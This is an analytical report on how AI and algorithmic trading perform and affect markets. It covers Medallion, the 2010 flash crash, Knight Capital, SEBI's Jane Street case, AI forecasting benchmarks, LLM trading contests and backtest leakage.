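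Rebecca Jackson points out in *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech, that the largest trading firms now match the big investment banks in trading revenue but rely on them for loans, payments and access to markets. Banks also guarantee that many of the firms' trades will settle. A bank that withdrew this support could stop a trading firm more quickly than any competitor.

Lending to traders has become a good business for banks. UA.News' *三家华尔街银行从股票交易中获得520亿美元收入*, citing CNBC, reports that five big banks earned $67 billion from their share-trading businesses in the first nine months of 2026, $7 billion more than in all of 2025. Much of the growth came from financing hedge funds. The best machines have therefore won a large and growing part of the trading business without driving out the banks.

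### What Medallion earned, and why it stayed small

The best-known record in machine trading belongs to the Medallion fund. The mathematician James Simons started it in 1988 at his firm, Renaissance Technologies, and staffed it mainly with scientists instead of traders. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after them. Renaissance charged unusually high fees, which in later years were 5 per cent of the fund's assets each year and 44 per cent of its profits. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start would have grown to almost $400 million before fees. He found that the fund had no losing year before fees, even during two severe falls in the American stock market.

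These figures have not been publicly audited the way an ordinary mutual fund's are. Still, Medallion's insiders became very rich, and Zuckerman puts its total trading gains above $100 billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its success.

Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, later one of the firm's leaders, as saying that its trades were right about 50.75 per cent of the time. If each trade won or lost one dollar, the average gain would be 1.5 cents per trade. After 1,000 independent trades, the expected gain would be $15, but chance would typically move the result by about $32 either way, leaving the trader with almost a one-in-three chance of being behind. After a million such trades, the expected gain would be $15,000 and chance would typically move the result by only about $1,000, so a loss would be practically impossible.

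This arithmetic explains how a modest forecasting ability can produce such steady profits. The fund needed a very large number of trades and reliable data on each of them. It also needed to know its costs precisely, because an error of two cents a trade would have turned the gain into a loss. The trades had to be independent of each other, which is not always the case, as quantitative funds learned from their losses in August 2007. Since the gain on each trade was so small, Medallion had to borrow money to make it worthwhile. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that contracts with banks had let Renaissance borrow far more than the ordinary limit for buying shares.

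Simons's firm chose to keep the fund small. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by about 2005, leaving the fund almost entirely owned by employees and former employees. For years it held the fund at about $10 billion and paid out the profits. If $10 billion could have grown by 66 per cent a year, it would have reached about $1.6 trillion in ten years. The firm most likely paid out the profits because its strategies could not earn the same return on much more money.

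Renaissance's other funds support this explanation. In 2005 the firm opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund to outsiders. Simons suggested that it might handle $100 billion, because it would hold shares for much longer than Medallion did. Both funds had access to the same data and much of the same research. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 per cent, according to the magazine *Institutional Investor*, while the funds open to outsiders lost between about a fifth and about a third.

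Renaissance probably keeps its best ideas for its own staff, but this is consistent with the capacity argument, because an idea that could absorb unlimited money would not need rationing. Medallion is therefore good evidence that an owner can keep a private advantage for thirty years and still be unable to use it to control the market.

### Funds marketed as run by AI

Funds that advertise their use of AI have done much less well. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in October 2017, used IBM's Watson system to choose American shares from news, company filings and market data. Over its first several years, it returned less than a cheap fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (2022), by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren, found that a wider group of AI-powered funds did not beat the market but did beat similar funds run by people.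 Chen and Ren attributed the advantage over human managers to lower trading costs, better choice of shares and fewer common mistakes, such as selling winners too early.

The first result is what one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since the price will already reflect much of what a fund learns by analysing public filings with widely available tools. The second result deserves some caution because the group was small and the period short.

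These funds are poor evidence about the best that AI trading can do. A firm whose system beat the market would have little reason to sell it to the public for less than 1 per cent a year. It would borrow money and trade for itself in secret, which is roughly what Renaissance did. Public funds also bought their systems before the current generation of language models existed. Situational Awareness, whose portfolio fell by 67 per cent in July 2026, does not belong in this group, because its managers were betting on companies that would profit from AI. Their loss is evidence about that bet and about borrowing, but not about letting a program choose the shares.

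### Who pays for speed

Other investors may gain or lose from machine trading whether or not any firm dominates. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied its effect on trading costs in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). The effect is hard to measure because programs tend to trade shares that are already cheap to trade. To get around this, they used a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which in 2003 began to update its displayed quotes automatically instead of having clerks do it by hand. Faster quotes were much more useful to programs than to people, and the exchange introduced them for some shares earlier than for others, so the researchers could compare shares that had the new system with shares still waiting for it.

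One study of roughly a thousand companies measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages per dollar traded. Where algorithmic trading increased, the gap between bid and offer narrowed for large companies, but there was no clear effect for small ones. Aldridge counts this study among the largely favourable early evidence on liquidity.

The same study also found that market makers earned more per trade, although they were charging investors less. They lost less to better-informed traders because automation let them change their quotes before those traders could take advantage of them. They passed on some of the saving to investors and kept the rest. The authors took this as a sign that the first firms with the new technology had some market power, which they expected competition to wear away.

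Competition on speed also has costs, which Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data list only completed trades, so they show only the winner of a race. The researchers therefore obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. They counted a race when several firms tried to take or cancel the same order at almost the same moment and at least one was too late.

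A typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British shares, had about one race a minute in its shares. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, and nothing else in the evidence on machine trading comes closer to dominance.

The prize in each race was only about half the smallest step by which a price can move. In total, the races cost investors about 0.005 per cent of what they traded, or £50 on a purchase of £1 million. The researchers estimated that market rules which ended the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and that the races were worth around $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. Investors get nothing useful for this money, since no one benefits when a price adjusts a few millionths of a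 second sooner. But the sum is small beside the $114 billion that specialist firms earned in 2025. Even if it has doubled since that estimate, most of their revenue must come from elsewhere.

Some new markets openly sell a head start. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, auctions early access to data on incoming orders. The Block's *Hyperliquid leapfrogs Bybit, Kraken and OKX in open interest* (2026) reports that a digital wallet linked to the market maker Wintermute won 76 per cent of the auctions for the best place over one month. Critics consider this unfair to smaller traders. Wintermute replies that an auction is a transparent way to compete for speed, and everyone can indeed see who is paying. The advantage is seeing orders slightly earlier, and a firm can buy it without being able to forecast anything beyond the next few trades.

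### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt, and many had withdrawn their orders. By half past two in New York, standing orders to buy the E-mini, the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would last.

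High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. By 2.41 they held about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, so they began to sell as well. Between 2.41 and 2.44 the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. With few other buyers left, the fast firms passed contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. The program was built on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers, but most of the buying came from firms that would sell again within seconds.

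By 2:45:28, orders to buy the E-mini had dropped to about $58 million. The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Other buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to rise.

The disturbance had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many market makers stopped quoting because they could not tell whether their data were right. Some sell orders then met placeholder bids that no one had expected to use, and shares in a few large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier.

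In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined what the fast firms did. They used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, which identified each account by a code. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large a position they built up. Only 16 qualified as high-frequency traders. These accounts behaved during the crash much as they had on the earlier days. They took small positions, reversed them quickly, and never held anything close to the amount the mutual fund wanted to sell.

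The fast firms therefore did not start the crash, and nothing suggests that they planned to profit from it. But they provided much less liquidity than the trading volume suggested. By trying to get out of their positions before slower traders, they added to the pressure when prices fell and, in Aldridge's account, amplified the crash.

In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving the market with orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors had argued that his orders contributed to the imbalance on 6 May 2010, but how much they contributed is still disputed. Neither Sarao nor the mutual fund had an exceptional forecast, and the program that did the most damage could not learn.

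### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's own software nearly destroyed the firm. Knight was then one of the largest American trading firms, handling about a tenth of all trading in American shares, for itself and for customers. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for a trading service that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning. A technician copied the code to seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function. It was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's request, but an earlier software change had disconnected the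 counter that made it stop.

The server received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of orders. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion worth of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and no one acted on them. A group of investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival, Getco, soon agreed to buy it.

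Much of Knight's loss became other traders' gain, as usually happens when a market participant mistakenly buys high and sells low. Knight's large market share made the loss worse, because a smaller firm would not have had the credit or connections to make such large mistakes so quickly. Size would also worsen the mistakes of a firm that connected a much better forecasting system to its trading programs.

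### Jane Street in India

In an interim order on 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, accused Jane Street of making money by moving prices. That is a much stronger form of power than that of Kyle's informed trader, who makes money despite moving them. SEBI issued the order without hearing the firm first. It barred Jane Street from Indian markets and demanded about ₹48.4 billion ($567 million) in allegedly unlawful gains.

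The case concerns options on the Bank Nifty, an index of large Indian banks' shares. An index option pays according to the level of the index on a fixed date, called the expiry day. Trading in these options was far larger than trading in the bank shares themselves, and according to SEBI, Jane Street exploited this difference. On the morning of an expiry day, it allegedly bought bank shares and futures quickly enough to lift the index. While the index was high, it took a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. Later it sold the shares, and the index came down. SEBI also describes a second pattern, in which the firm traded heavily near the close to push the index's final value in the direction that favoured its options.

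SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. In its order, SEBI says Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about ₹43.7 billion that morning, and built up options equivalent to a bet of about ₹321 billion against the index, more than seven times as much. The firm lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and gained about ₹7.3 billion on the options.

In the previous section, price impact used up two thirds of a trader's edge, but with a second position like this one, it can become the source of the profit. If a trader's buying lifts an index by 1 per cent and the trader later has to sell at the old prices, it loses at most 1 per cent of the purchase. A bet on the fall seven times as large would gain about 7 per cent of the purchase. The trader needs no unusual insight into the banks, because it knows better than any rival what it will do next.

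Jane Street denies manipulation. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm calls the trades conventional index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. If small investors buy so many options that option prices imply a higher index than the bank shares do, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. These orders, which bring the two prices together, look much like the ones SEBI objects to. The firm also told the tribunal that the shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, which would be unexpected if it were controlling them.

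The size of the options position is harder to explain. An arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal to protect itself if the whole index moves. Here one side was seven times the other, so Jane Street was mostly betting on a fall. That does not prove manipulation, because a firm may do some arbitrage and also expect the index to drop. But the defence of conventional arbitrage covers only the matched part of the position.

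The regulator's own record is mixed. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* describes two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. Both reportedly found no proof that Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its options. The firm has asked for these reviews and for detailed trading records. SEBI says it has already handed over everything it relied on, along with more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that the firm should explain its strategy.

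No one has yet ruled on the main question. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that, after hearings in October 2026, the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its order on the dispute over documents. Mint said the order was due on 21 October. SEBI says it is still investigating and would probably withdraw the interim order if Jane Street could satisfy it. The firm paid the disputed money into an escrow account in July 2025, and SEBI then lifted the ban. Two months later Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

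The disputed sum is only part of what Jane Street earned in India. According to SEBI figures in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25*, the firm gained about ₹444 billion on index options from January 2023 to March 2025 and lost about ₹77 billion in other markets, for a net profit of ₹367 billion, or roughly $4.3 billion. SEBI calls about 13 per cent of that profit unlawful. Much of the rest may be what an informed trader can expect in a market full of noise traders. Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* reports SEBI's finding that 91 per cent of individuals who traded futures and options in the financial year to March 2025 lost money.

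If SEBI is right, the firm's skill did give it power over prices for a few hours at a time, but only because it could spend billions of rupees in a market small enough for that money to move prices. Better forecasts alone would not have given it that power, and may not have been necessary. In September 2026 SEBI accused two much smaller Indian companies of a similar scheme in less heavily traded shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The state could also shut out the most profitable trading firm in the world with a single order, but did so only after more than two years of trading and two inconclusive reviews.

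## How well current AI forecasts prices and events

Trading firms keep their best forecasts secret, so outsiders have to judge AI by public tests. In 2026 AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about events. They have done much worse at picking investments, where traders earn nothing from a correct forecast if others have already acted on the same view.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

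Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly finished near the top of large forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about the future, so no model can have read the answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from data such as share prices and interest rates. The rest are market questions, taken from forecasting sites where people have already put a probability on the answer. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at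 the World Cup.

AI systems were still well behind superforecasters in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017. It estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

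The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading AI system came from the company Cassi AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. The data therefore show no clear difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the systems are as good.

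AI reached this level on dataset questions in May, earlier than on market questions. This is unsurprising because dataset questions mostly involve looking up a series and working out how often it has moved by a given amount. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table of results on dataset questions.

The evidence for the human side of the comparison is weak. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the new systems have answered different ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

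### Whether the systems beat the market price

A trader has to beat the current price, which is a different test from matching a superforecaster. ForecastBench can be used to check whether a system does this, because each market question comes with the site's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. However, a system can simply copy that probability. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had seen, where 1 would be a perfect match.

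Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier score B into an index:

100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess scores 50. These were the results for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
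| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |

The basic models would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price instead of adjusting it. Without the price, they did little better than guessing. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were clearly less accurate than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, it found none that were clearly more accurate. The correction matters because a few of 527 unskilled forecasters will look good by luck.

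Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so it is fair to judge each separately, and on that basis luck is an unlikely explanation for either lead. This is decent evidence that a machine can improve on a crowd's forecast, but these crowds are easier to beat than Wall Street. Much of the data comes from Metaculus, where nobody trades, and Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, so errors can persist because correcting them earns little or no money.

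The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on a harder market, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and did about as well as the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Relying on the market is a sensible way to make accurate forecasts, but a poor way to make money. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better. For instance, they gave a cut in September 2025 a probability of 100 per cent when the market was in the low 90s. However, moving from 92 to 100 per cent improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064, so one such success is weak evidence of skill.

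### Professionals, bots and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives people and bots the same questions at the same time, which makes the comparison fairer. In its spring 2026 tournament, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the results of the earlier rounds.

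| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The score depends on how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1 per cent less. The bots had therefore almost matched the professionals within a year, after four rounds with no clear improvement.

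The bots did best on questions that asked for a number, where they beat the professionals by 3.5 points. They lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 points on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine. Averaging also helped the bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

According to Hindustan Times, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions ran for up to four months and included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible. The newspaper reports the placings but not the points, so the margin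 of victory is unclear.

The world's best human forecasters may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring cup.

The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he built his bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that the owner of an AI system would struggle to keep excellent forecasts of public events to itself. AI forecasts are also cheap to buy. The start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while a superforecasting team can charge more than $10,000 and can take a week.

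None of these contests tests conditional questions, which are the ones a government most wants answered. A minister considering a ban on wheat exports, for example, needs to know what will happen to bread prices with the ban and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test.

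### An AI analyst for mutual funds

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh studied how much American mutual funds could have gained from 1990 to 2020 by making better use of public information. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, reports that they spent a year looking for a mistake because they did not believe their own results.

According to LeCompte's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?*, the researchers' "AI analyst" was a random forest rather than a language model. A random forest builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their predictions. The researchers gave theirs 170 kinds of input, including company accounts, analysts' forecasts, interest rates and the tone of companies' calls with investors. They retrained it every year on the data available up to then, starting with the 1980s.

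The program then went through the holdings of 3,337 funds, one quarter at a time. It ranked shares by expected performance and, where it could, replaced weak ones with similar shares that looked better. If a holding looked especially bad, the program sold it and put the money into an index fund. It had to keep the fund's size and general style. At the end of each quarter, the researchers recorded the gain and reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings, so gains did not compound.

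The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million, and it outperformed 93 per cent of managers over the whole period. It relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and how much its shares traded, but combined them in complex ways. The team concluded that public information is expensive to use even when it is free to obtain, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about why prices cannot reflect all available information.

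The study changes one fund at a time and leaves the rest of history unchanged. Noh warns that "much of the advantage would go away" if every investor used the tool, probably because beating a benchmark means taking money from other investors. If 1,000 funds had each gained $17.1 million in the same quarter, everyone else would have lost about $17 billion. Those investors would have noticed, and the funds' buying would have raised the prices of the shares the program picked.

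The researchers also had hindsight that their program lacked, because they chose the random forest knowing that it had since worked well on many problems. The method took its usual form only in 2001, so no manager could have used it in the 1990s. The study is good evidence that managers once missed a lot in public data, but much weaker evidence about what a fund could earn today, when many rivals use similar methods.

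### Language models with real money

Early work on trading with language models was encouraging. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 judge whether news was good or bad for a company. A strategy based on its answers earned about 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs, enough to more than double an investor's money in a year. But because the strategy changes its holdings every day, trading costs could consume the whole gain on shares that are expensive to trade.

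In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded on their own. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models each started with $10,000 to trade derivatives on six cryptocurrencies, with the option to borrow. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news, and chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position.

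After just over two weeks of a crypto trading contest between six AI models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was up 22.3 per cent and DeepSeek's V3.1 was up 4.9 per cent, according to Malik's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (2025). The four American models lost money. OpenAI's model lost the most, 63 per cent, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

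One trade shows how much luck was involved. On 19 October Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought bitcoin worth about $67,000. By the next day the price had risen less than 3 per cent, which earned the model about 18 per cent of its account. If the price had first fallen 1.5 per cent, an automatic sale would have lost it about 10 per cent of the account. Just before the position closed, Claude was 23 per cent ahead, slightly more than Qwen's winning return, but it finished the contest with a loss.

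Nof1 then ran four contests in which eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks. The models lost about a third of their money overall and made a profit in only six of 32 results, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament* (2025) reports that an unreleased version of xAI's Grok made money in all four contests and gained 12 per cent on average. The other seven models therefore made a profit in two of their 28 attempts. Because the four contests covered the same shares over the same two weeks, Grok could have profited in all of them from one lucky view of the market.

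Some of the losses came from trading too much. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models are good at research but don't know how much weight to give each factor that moves a share price, and that they misjudge when to trade and how much. Under the square-root law, a badly judged order size can wipe out the profit from even an excellent forecast.

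By May 2026 the blog Flat Circle had followed 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each, but the middle-ranked model did so in only two. Models have done better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund run by language models, says ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the more common direction would have been right.

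These contests probably underestimate what AI trading can do, because the models had little of the data a hedge fund buys and paid more to trade than a professional would. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects the owners of a successful one would keep quiet about it. Several AI forecasting companies already sell to hedge funds, the quickest buyers according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

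### How many trades it takes to rule out luck

The arithmetic behind Medallion's steady profits works for any winning rate. If a trader wins a share p of n independent one-dollar trades, the expected total is n(2p − 1) dollars, while chance typically moves it by about √n. The edge therefore stands out from chance by a factor of

(2p − 1)√n

By the usual standard, a result counts as more than luck if this factor comes out at 1.96 or higher. For a real edge to pass that test four times out of five, its expected value has to be about 2.8, so the number of trades needed is

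n = (2.8 / (2p − 1))²

| Trades won | Independent trades needed | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50.75% | 34,800 | 14 years |
| 51% | 19,600 | 8 years |
| 52% | 4,900 | 2 years |
| 55% | 780 | 4 months |
| 60% | 200 | 1 month |

The top row is Medallion's reported winning rate. A fund that makes thousands of trades a day could confirm that edge within weeks, but a language model in a two-week contest could not. Even Qwen's 1,418 trades are too few to confirm a winning rate of 52 per cent, and they were far from independent because technology shares tend to rise and fall together.

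Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a year's return above the interest on cash divided by how much that return typically varies (its standard deviation). A fund with a ratio of 1 is doing well. A trader would need a ratio of about 10 for two weeks of returns to stand out from chance by two standard deviations.

Having many contestants also makes it harder to tell skill from luck. If eight models each have an even chance of ending in profit, at least one will do so 99.6 per cent of the time, so the fact that every contest had a winner is little evidence of skill. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka bahiste çuvalladı* describes a test of betting on English football in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 34 per cent on its first attempt and lost everything on its second.

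Luck may partly explain the best-known success of AI forecasting. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet money on events. Someone making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. But if a million people tried, about 18 could succeed by luck, and Kalshi and its rival Polymarket together have millions of users. The developer builds forecasting systems for a living, so skill probably played a large part. FutureSearch's smaller gain, 6 per cent on $100,000 since June, is perhaps more typical.

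### Backtests and what the model has already read

Trading firms usually test a strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests can be misleading when the strategy uses a language model. The training data for a model built in 2025 includes accounts of the March 2020 share crash and the recovery that followed. If a researcher asks the model to trade as though it were February 2020, it may draw on those accounts instead of making a real prediction. Researchers call this leakage or look-ahead bias.

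*The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, tested how well language models recall economic figures and share-market data from before and after the models' training data ended. For some important series, the models gave exact values from the earlier period. Telling them to ignore anything after a certain date did not stop them from using what they remembered. Hiding company names also gave limited protection, because the models could often identify a company from a few clues.

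Memory's effect on profit is less predictable. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin ran the same news-trading strategy with the original headlines and again with the companies' names removed. Within the model's training period, the strategy made more profit without the names, though it should have made less if its success had come mainly from memory. They concluded that the model's general impressions of well-known companies had interfered with its reading of the headlines, and that this reduced profit by more than memory increased it. Training data probably includes the level of a famous share index many times, but rarely an ordinary company's return on a particular day.

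A team at Tsinghua University tried to stop AI models from recalling how shares had performed by disguising every Chinese share in a backtest that ran from 2024 to April 2026. Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks* reports that five of ten models beat the market index, and the best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, gained 85.3 per cent against the index's 36.9 per cent. The researchers then subtracted the returns from holding broad types of share that happened to do well. The remaining return, from choosing particular companies, was 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for all the others. Some models may still have recognised the shares, but that should have improved their results, so it cannot easily explain why they were so poor.

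Forecasts of events have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that AI beat superforecasters had tested their models on questions whose answers were already known. Forecasting start-ups also train their bots by repeatedly replaying old questions with news from the time, but a web page edited later or a newer language model can easily reveal the answer.

The safest way to test AI forecasts is to use events that haven't happened yet. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and place imaginary $100 bets, with a bookmaker's odds for comparison. Every match began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have learned the results in training. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid leakage the same way, so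 their results deserve more trust than those of a backtest.

### What more data cannot fix

Some events stay uncertain however much data a system has. The standard example is the weather, which is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its present state grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every d days. It grows from its starting size E₀ to the size E at which the forecast becomes useless after

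d × log₂(E / E₀)

days. If errors double every two days and the forecast is useless once they have grown 128-fold, it lasts for 14 days. Halving the starting error, which might take an expensive new network of satellites, adds only two days.

Better measurement helps even less in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. Hindustan Times puts the limit of weather forecasting at about 15 days. An oracle asked about a wheat shortage within six months therefore cannot predict each day's weather in the growing season. It can estimate the odds of a drought, but its best estimate of the chance of a shortage may stay at 80 per cent however intelligent it becomes.

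Rare events are hard to forecast because the past contains so few of them. If a certain kind of financial crisis has not happened in 60 years, its probability could still be as high as 5 per cent a year, since at that rate 60 years would pass without one about one time in twenty. More detailed records of the same 60 years would add no crises, but they might still help if they revealed how crises start, for example by showing which banks owe each other money.

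It is also hard to tell who forecasts rare events well. Suppose the true probability is 2 per cent, one forecaster says 2 per cent, and another says 1 per cent. An insurer that trusted the second would charge half of what it needed to. But their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0001 on average, and it would take about 3,100 independent questions for that gap to reach twice the size that chance typically produces. Metaculus compared its bots with professionals on 99 questions. Current contests therefore cannot show whether AI systems judge the risk of a war or a crash very well or very badly.

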